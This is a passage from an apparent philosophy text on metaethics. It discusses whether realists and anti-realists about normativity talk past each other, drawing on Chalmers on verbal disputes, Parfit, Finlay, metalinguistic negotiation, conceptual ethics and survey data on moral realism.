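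Introducing a new concept of "should" that has real authority would not help. McPherson and Plunkett point out that if nothing has this authority, the new word will fail to refer to anything, just as "phlogiston" did. We could still assess moral talk by some norm without authority, but the rules of a children's treehouse club are norms of that kind too. The most we might be able to say for our norm is that, by its own standard, we should use it.

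Williams avoids "should" and instead makes what he calls recommendations, which are empirical claims about which option would best satisfy the error theorist's desires. He admits that following a recommendation may be arbitrary, in the sense that no normative reason supports doing so. But he thinks it would be very odd for someone to see that an option would get them what they want and refuse it for lack of a normative reason. This is a good but limited reply, since it amounts to a prediction about what error theorists will do.

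Error theorists could also follow Carnap and say "let's keep moral talk", which is a proposal and so neither true nor false. This seems to me the best option. But it would let them settle a question about what to do without describing a normative fact, and Gibbard thinks we do that whenever we use "ought". They would then have to explain why our ordinary use is different.

### Deliberating without reasons

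Williams assumes that people can decide by considering their desires without treating those desires as reasons. Lenman (2014), in *Deliberation, Schmeliberation*, raises a related possibility against Enoch's third premise. "Schmeliberation" is his term for practical thinking that answers only to what we happen to care about. His example is Albert, who has a free hour and turns on the radio to hear Bach because he loves the music and values a life with such things in it. Albert's desires support and limit one another, unlike those of someone who just has an urge to turn on radios. He can schmeliberate well or badly without any irreducible normative truths. Lenman adds that if Enoch stopped believing in such truths, he would still care about his family and projects, and would go on making decisions about them.

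Hambly (2025), in *Practical Deliberation is Normative*, argues that people who deliberate always weigh what they take to be reasons. Suppose you are choosing between law school and a job in philosophy. You can try to settle this by asking what you want, but not by asking what Napoleon would do in your place. Hambly thinks this is because you take your wants, and not Napoleon's, to count for or against the options. If so, an error theorist who follows one of Williams's recommendations is still thinking in normative terms. Hambly concludes that if normativity is an illusion, "it's one that we are trapped in".

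I find this persuasive, and Lenman can accept most of it. He doesn't deny that Albert has reasons, but he thinks that when Albert talks about them, Albert is expressing desires that he identifies with on reflection. So Lenman and Enoch can agree that nobody could deliberate without thinking about reasons, and still disagree about what such thinking is.

Hambly notes that the link between deliberation and normative thought is central to both Enoch's argument and Gibbard's theory, and that the conclusion echoes Korsgaard. All three can explain why Ana can't do without the concept of a reason. Enoch can say she needs it to look for a truth, Gibbard that she needs it to plan, and Korsgaard that she needs it to find a principle she can act on. So her need for the concept is not evidence for one of these views over the others.

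It does limit what Carnap's practical decision could be about. A community could stop using "duty" or "morally wrong", as abolitionists want, and describe Ben and his sofa without those terms. But its members would still have to decide whether this was a good idea, and they would do so by weighing what they took to be reasons.

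## Are realists and anti-realists talking past each other?

Enoch, Gibbard and Korsgaard can agree that Ana needs the concept of a reason to decide what to do, but only if they mean the same thing by "reason". Parfit suspected that many of his opponents did not mean what he meant by it. If he was right, the two sides in at least some arguments over realism are using the word for different concepts and have not yet identified a claim they disagree about.

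### When a dispute is merely verbal

William James described a group of people arguing about whether a man goes round a squirrel. The squirrel is on a tree trunk, and as the man walks round the tree it moves too, so the trunk is always between them. James said that the answer depends on what "go round" means. The man is first north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, so in one sense he goes round it. But he is never behind it or beside it, so in another sense he doesn't. Once everyone sees this, they have nothing left to argue about.

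David Chalmers uses this example in *Verbal Disputes* to explain what makes a dispute verbal. Roughly, a dispute is verbal when it arises entirely from a disagreement about what some word means. The parties need not mean different things by the word. Both sides might intend "go round" in whatever sense other English speakers use it, in which case one side has a false belief about English, but the argument is just as pointless. Some verbal disputes do matter, for instance when a court has to decide whether a killing counts as murder.

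It is often hard to say what a word means, so Chalmers offers a test that doesn't require a definition:

1. Ban the disputed word.
2. Look for a sentence without it that the parties still disagree about, where this is part of what they were arguing about before.
3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute was not wholly verbal. If there isn't, it probably was.

If two people disagree about whether a defendant is a murderer, they will usually still disagree about whether he stabbed the victim after they stop using the word "murderer". But two astronomers who disagree about whether Pluto is a planet may agree about everything else, including its size and orbit.

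The third step has an exception. If a language had only one moral word, "good", banning it would leave people without the words to state any moral disagreement, but they might still disagree.

### Banning "reason" and "normative"

The test works well on some disputes about reasons. Broome notes in *Giving reasons and given reasons* that most philosophers would say the fact that walnuts will kill you *is* a reason not to eat them, while Parfit says it *gives* you a reason. If we ban the word "reason", both sides can say that this fact counts against eating walnuts, and it is hard to see what they still disagree about.

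Philosophers who disagree about whether something is normative often mean different things by the word. Suppose one says that etiquette is normative because it sets standards, and another says that it isn't, because people may have no good reason to meet them. They may still agree that etiquette sets standards and that it is sometimes fine to ignore them.

Bernard Williams's dispute with Parfit is more difficult. Williams held, roughly, that people have a reason to do something only if sound deliberation from what they already care about could lead them to do it. Suppose keeping her promise to Ben would serve nothing Ana cares about. Williams would say she has no reason to keep it, while Parfit might say she still has one.

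Chalmers suggests replacing a disputed word with two new ones, one for each side's definition. Here, a reason₁ is a consideration that could lead Ana to act in the way Williams described. Williams and Parfit can agree that her promise doesn't give her a reason₁ to go. But Parfit has no definition of reason₂. He can say that it is something that counts in favour of going, but Williams may reply that he meant that too. If we also ban "counts in favour", "ought", "should" and "good", Parfit has no way to state his view.

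The same happens if Ana's friend argues with an error theorist. They agree about the promise, the sofa and the three flights of stairs, and without normative words they can't find anything to disagree about. So either their dispute was verbal, or they disagree about something they can't state without normative words.

Chalmers thinks that moral disputes are substantive rather than verbal. If two people agree about a vehicle's wheels, engine and uses but not about whether it is a car, we readily call their dispute verbal. But a Kantian and a consequentialist who agree on all the other facts about an act still seem able to really disagree about whether it is right. He calls a concept *bedrock* if people can have a substantive disagreement involving it that nobody can clarify in more basic terms. "Ought", "conscious" and "exist" may all express such concepts.

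Chalmers admits that he has no foolproof way to identify bedrock concepts. If a concept resists analysis, or if people can accept any description in other terms and still find the question open, that is some evidence that the concept is bedrock. But anyone losing an argument could claim to have reached bedrock, so he thinks we should accept the claim only rarely. Someone who thinks the dispute about Ana's reason is verbal will deny that it is one of these rare cases. The test therefore doesn't settle whether Parfit and Williams really disagree, though it does show that we would need to know whether the concept in dispute is bedrock.

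### Do realists just accept more basic concepts?

One proposal is that realists and anti-realists disagree mainly about whether to admit bedrock concepts, which nobody can explain in other terms. On this view, realists are willing to use such concepts, while anti-realists want people to say what standard they are using before anyone asks whether a claim is true. If one person takes "wrong" to mean "causes needless suffering" and another takes it to mean "breaks rules that everyone would agree to", an anti-realist of this sort thinks that each can say something true, and that it makes no sense to ask which act is *really* wrong.

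Parfit thinks we shouldn't expect to explain normative concepts in non-normative terms, any more than we can explain time in non-temporal terms. He teaches his normative concept with examples, such as the badness of suffering. This makes it difficult for him to show that someone else lacks the concept, because he can't give them a definition and see whether they accept it.

The proposal doesn't work as an account of realism in general. Frank Jackson is a realist, but he thinks the right network of connections could explain what moral words mean. Chalmers points out that expressivists can accept bedrock moral concepts, since they may think that moral disputes are substantive and that no other words can replace the moral ones. They can think this without believing that moral concepts pick out any properties. So the proposal captures a disagreement between Parfit and philosophers who want definitions,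 but Gibbard might take Parfit's side.

### Parfit's charge

Parfit thought that many philosophers had overlooked the idea of a normative truth. Patrick Nowell-Smith, for example, took the fundamental question of ethics to be "What shall I do?" Parfit replies that even the wisest adviser can't answer this question for someone else. If Ana says "I shall go to the concert" and her friend says "No, you won't", the friend is making a prediction or announcing a contrary decision. "What *should* I do?" is a different question, and someone else might know the answer. If Nowell-Smith was asking the first question and Parfit the second, they could both be right.

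Finlay (2017), in *Defining Normativity*, reports that Parfit later took this charge further, distinguishing as many as five senses of "normative" and calling naturalism "close to nihilism" about the facts he had in mind. Parfit said he understood what Williams meant by "a reason" but didn't mean the same thing himself. He thought this was charitable, because it seemed so obvious to him that normative facts could not be natural facts that he found it hard to believe anyone with his concept would deny it.

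Telling people that they lack a concept they have written books about may be uncharitable. The claim also implies that they can neither agree nor disagree with Parfit, since a naturalist who came to say "there are irreducibly normative reasons" might still be using the wrong concept.

### Finlay's case for a shared subject

Finlay was sceptical of Parfit's charge at first but came to think it had some merit. Almost everyone agrees that "Ana ought to go" expresses a normative judgment, but they may mean different things by "normative". Parfit means that the judgment is about a normative fact, while Gibbard means that it plays a certain role in people's decisions. Realists and expressivists don't even agree on all the clearest examples. Expressivists often count "Keep off the grass!" as normative, but realists usually don't.

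Finlay's solution is to define normative judgments by pointing to examples. Eighteenth-century chemists disagreed about what water was made of, but they could agree that they were investigating the stuff in rivers and oceans. Parfit imagines that his hotel is on fire and he can escape only by jumping from a window. He concludes, "I ought to jump". Philosophers can similarly all ask what kind of judgment that is.

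One example isn't quite enough to identify the relevant kind of judgment, because the same judgment belongs to many kinds, including judgments about windows. So Finlay adds that it is the kind we try to reach to end our deliberations, and that we directly base our decisions on. Enoch and Gibbard both accept that normative judgments play this role, so they really disagree about a single subject when they dispute whether these judgments are beliefs or plans.

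Parfit might object that some people make decisions without making any judgments of the kind he means. Finlay replies that this doesn't matter as long as Parfit himself makes them, as he plainly does in the hotel example. If the examples Gibbard has in mind are of the same kind, he and Parfit are talking about the same thing. Finlay thinks they probably are, since both are human beings who speak English and apply words like "ought" to much the same acts.

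This seems to be a good answer to the most general version of Parfit's charge. It gives realists and expressivists a common subject without assuming that either side is right about it. But it shows only that they are studying the same *judgments*. When Parfit and Jackson argue about normative *properties*, they may still have different things in mind.

Finlay's own view illustrates how this could happen. He thinks that "Ana ought to catch the 8.15 bus" is about what has to happen to achieve some end, such as keeping her promise. An anthropologist could make this judgment without caring whether she keeps the promise. When a friend who wants her to keep it makes the same judgment, the judgment has the kind of force that interests philosophers. So the judgment is special because of both what it is about and the motivation of the person who makes it.

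According to Finlay, most theories account for only part of this. Expressivists see the motivation but overlook the fact about the bus. Naturalists, including Finlay himself, see the fact but may pay too little attention to the motivation. Non-naturalists see that the judgment has a special force and wrongly conclude that it must be about a special property. "Normativity" could then refer to ordinary facts about means and ends, to a relation between those facts and someone's desires, or to a property that nothing has. Parfit may mean the last and Jackson the first, in which case both can be right in what they say about "normativity".

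Parfit would reject this diagnosis, with some reason. Ana can wonder whether she should care about promises at all, and she doesn't seem to be asking what would serve some further end she already has. Finlay mentions this kind of worry but doesn't try to answer it fully here. His argument that philosophers study the same judgments doesn't depend on the answer.

### Metalinguistic negotiation

Two people who mean different things by a word may still have something to argue about. In *Metalinguistic Negotiation*, Sundell and Plunkett describe disputes in which speakers make compatible assertions but "negotiate how to use their words" and which concepts to use.

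For example, suppose Ana only told Ben "You can count on me" and never said "I promise". Her friend says that she promised, and Carla says that she didn't, though both know exactly what Ana said. The friend uses "promise" for any assurance that invites someone to rely on it, while Carla uses it only when the speaker explicitly undertakes an obligation. So what each of them says is true in their own sense of the word.

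Carla and the friend still have a good reason to keep arguing. If people call Ana's remark a promise, they will expect her to turn up and blame her if she doesn't. The friend wants people to use the word "promise" for such remarks, and Carla wants them to use it more narrowly. The two disagree about which concept of a promise to use, although neither has mentioned words or concepts.

Plunkett and Sundell apply this idea to Hare's story of a missionary who meets cannibals who also use "good" as a general term of praise but apply it to quite different people. Philosophers have often inferred from the disagreement between the missionary and the cannibals that they must mean the same thing by "good". But they might mean different things and disagree about which qualities to praise. In *Varieties of metalinguistic negotiation*, Plunkett and Sundell stress that we can see the problem with the inference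 without proving that this is happening. So Parfit could be right that Williams uses a different concept, and the two philosophers could still really disagree about which concept should guide people.

An obvious objection is that people don't *think* they are arguing about words. The friend and Carla would say they are arguing about what Ana did. A realist and an error theorist would be even more reluctant to say they were negotiating over the word "reason". Plunkett and Sundell (2025), in *Desacordo e a semântica de termos normativos e avaliativos*, a Portuguese translation of their work, reply that a dispute over concepts may not look like one, even to the speakers.

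Realists and anti-realists can certainly talk past each other. Suppose two people have both lifted a box, and one says "It's heavy" and the other says "No, it isn't". They probably agree about its weight. They are working out how heavy a box has to be before two people should carry it, and they can do this without a theory of what they are doing.

But the reply only removes an obstacle to the view that realists and error theorists are negotiating. To show that they are, we would need some evidence that they mean different things and would treat a decision about how to use the word as settling the matter. The helpers will be satisfied once they agree which boxes need two people, but the error theorist won't be satisfied if everybody agrees to call promises "reasons", because this wouldn't show that promises really count in favour of anything.

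In *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, Teresa Marques argues that such negotiations are neither necessary nor sufficient for genuine normative disputes, and that a full account of them needs stronger commitments about normativity. Something does seem to be left unexplained. If the missionary and the cannibals disagree about how they *should* use "good", they have a normative disagreement about the word. A realist will say one of them is right, and Gibbard will say they have conflicting plans. If we say instead that they also mean different things by "should", we have to find a third disagreement to explain the second. So metalinguistic negotiation can move a normative dispute from one word to another, but it doesn't explain what normative disputes are.

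### Which concepts should we have?

In a metalinguistic negotiation, people argue about which concept to use without saying so. Philosophers can also ask openly which concept to use, and McPherson and Plunkett call this conceptual ethics. An account of the concepts we already have succeeds if it describes our thought and talk correctly, however bad those concepts are. Conceptual ethics, by contrast, can recommend a concept that nobody has ever used.

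In their later paper, McPherson and Plunkett argue that several famous arguments about the concepts we have give better support to conclusions about which ones we should have. One of them resembles Korsgaard's argument against realism:

1. People sometimes have to ask why they must do something very hard.
2. So they ought to deliberate with concepts that let them answer this question in a way that makes sense to them.
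3. If realism is true of our moral concepts, those concepts don't let them do this.

It follows that if realism is true of our moral concepts, we ought not to deliberate with them. But realism could still be true of them, because they might be bad concepts. To show that it is false, Korsgaard would have to establish that our existing concepts do let people answer the question.

They treat Enoch's shmagency objection the same way. Even if it shows that constitutivists can't explain how Ana could choose non-arbitrarily, constitutivism might still be true of her concepts. The objection would then give her a reason to adopt concepts of the kind Enoch favours. Parfit feared that he would have wasted much of his life if there were no irreducibly normative truths. McPherson and Plunkett suggest that his work could have been worthwhile even if ordinary people had never been talking about such truths,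 because he might have discovered what they *should* be talking about.

But this would help Parfit only if there were irreducibly normative properties for the new concepts to pick out, so the choice between concepts here depends partly on what exists.

Their third example is subjectivism, here the view that people who make moral claims are describing their own attitudes. Critics say it leaves the friend and Carla with nothing to disagree about, since each could be describing their own attitudes correctly. One question is whether our concepts allow a deeper kind of disagreement, and another is how much it matters that they do. If our concepts don't allow it but it matters a lot, we have a reason to change them. If they do allow it but it doesn't matter much, someone might recommend subjectivist concepts because it would be easier to know whether claims that use them are true.

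McPherson and Plunkett don't say that Korsgaard and Enoch intended their arguments this way, and it would be surprising if they had. Enoch in particular wants to know what there actually is reason to do. But the distinction helps us work out what evidence each argument needs. Studies of how people think and talk bear directly on what our concepts are like, but much less directly on which concepts we should use.

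### Evidence about what people mean

In *The Psychology of Meta-Ethics* (2008), the psychologists Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley tested whether ordinary people think of morality as objective. They gave participants statements about science, ethics, social conventions and taste, and asked whether each was true, false or a matter of opinion. They also told participants that someone else disagreed with them, and asked whether that person had to be mistaken or whether it was possible that neither of them was. Participants treated ethical statements as almost as objective as scientific ones, and much more objective than statements about convention or taste. But their answers varied a lot between issues. They were less likely to treat a claim about abortion as objective than the claim that robbing a bank to pay for a holiday is wrong.

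Later work has produced different results. In *Anti-Realist Pluralism* (2020), Thomas Pölzler and Jennifer Wright explained the options more carefully and checked whether participants had understood them. Most answers favoured anti-realist views, though not always the same one.

Lance Bush and David Moss argued in 2020 that most participants in this kind of research don't interpret the questions as the researchers intend. For example, if you're told that another person disagrees with you about abortion, you might say that neither of you need be mistaken because you suspect they have a different case in mind, or just to be polite. Neither reason implies that you think moral truth depends on people's attitudes. Apparent evidence for realism has the same problem. Someone who says that robbery is truly wrong, and not a matter of opinion, may only mean that they feel very sure about it.

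Philosophers should understand the questions better. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, to which 1,785 philosophers responded, about 62% accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 26% accepted or leaned towards anti-realism. A more detailed question got these results:

| View | Accept or lean towards |
|---|---|
| Naturalist realism | 32% |
| Non-naturalism | 27% |
| Constructivism | 21% |
| Expressivism | 11% |
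| Error theory | 5% |

The 62% therefore includes people who disagree about whether normative properties are natural. Creeping minimalism also makes it unclear how an expressivist who believes in moral facts should answer the simpler question. Still, most philosophers seem to connect realism with the view that moral judgments are beliefs. In the earlier 2009 survey, the correlation between these two views was about 0.56, the strongest between any two answers.

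Data like these can count against claims about what people mean. If a philosopher says that everyone uses "wrong" to talk about facts that don't depend on attitudes, and careful studies find that most people say otherwise, that is evidence against the claim, but it isn't decisive. People can use a word competently and have false beliefs about how it works, just as most English speakers can't state the rules for using "the". Someone who says that morality is relative may still argue about Ana's promise as if there were a single right answer, so we would have to look at how people argue as well as what they say about morality.

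Chalmers gives a reason not to expect too much even from perfect data about ordinary usage. If we discovered that the word "free" picks out only one kind of freedom, we would still have to ask which kind is worth having. Similarly, a survey might show that "reason" ordinarily means what Williams meant by it. Ana would then have no reason, in the ordinary sense, to keep a promise that serves nothing she cares about. Parfit could concede this, introduce a new word for what he had in mind, and go on arguing with the error theorist about whether that word applied to anything.
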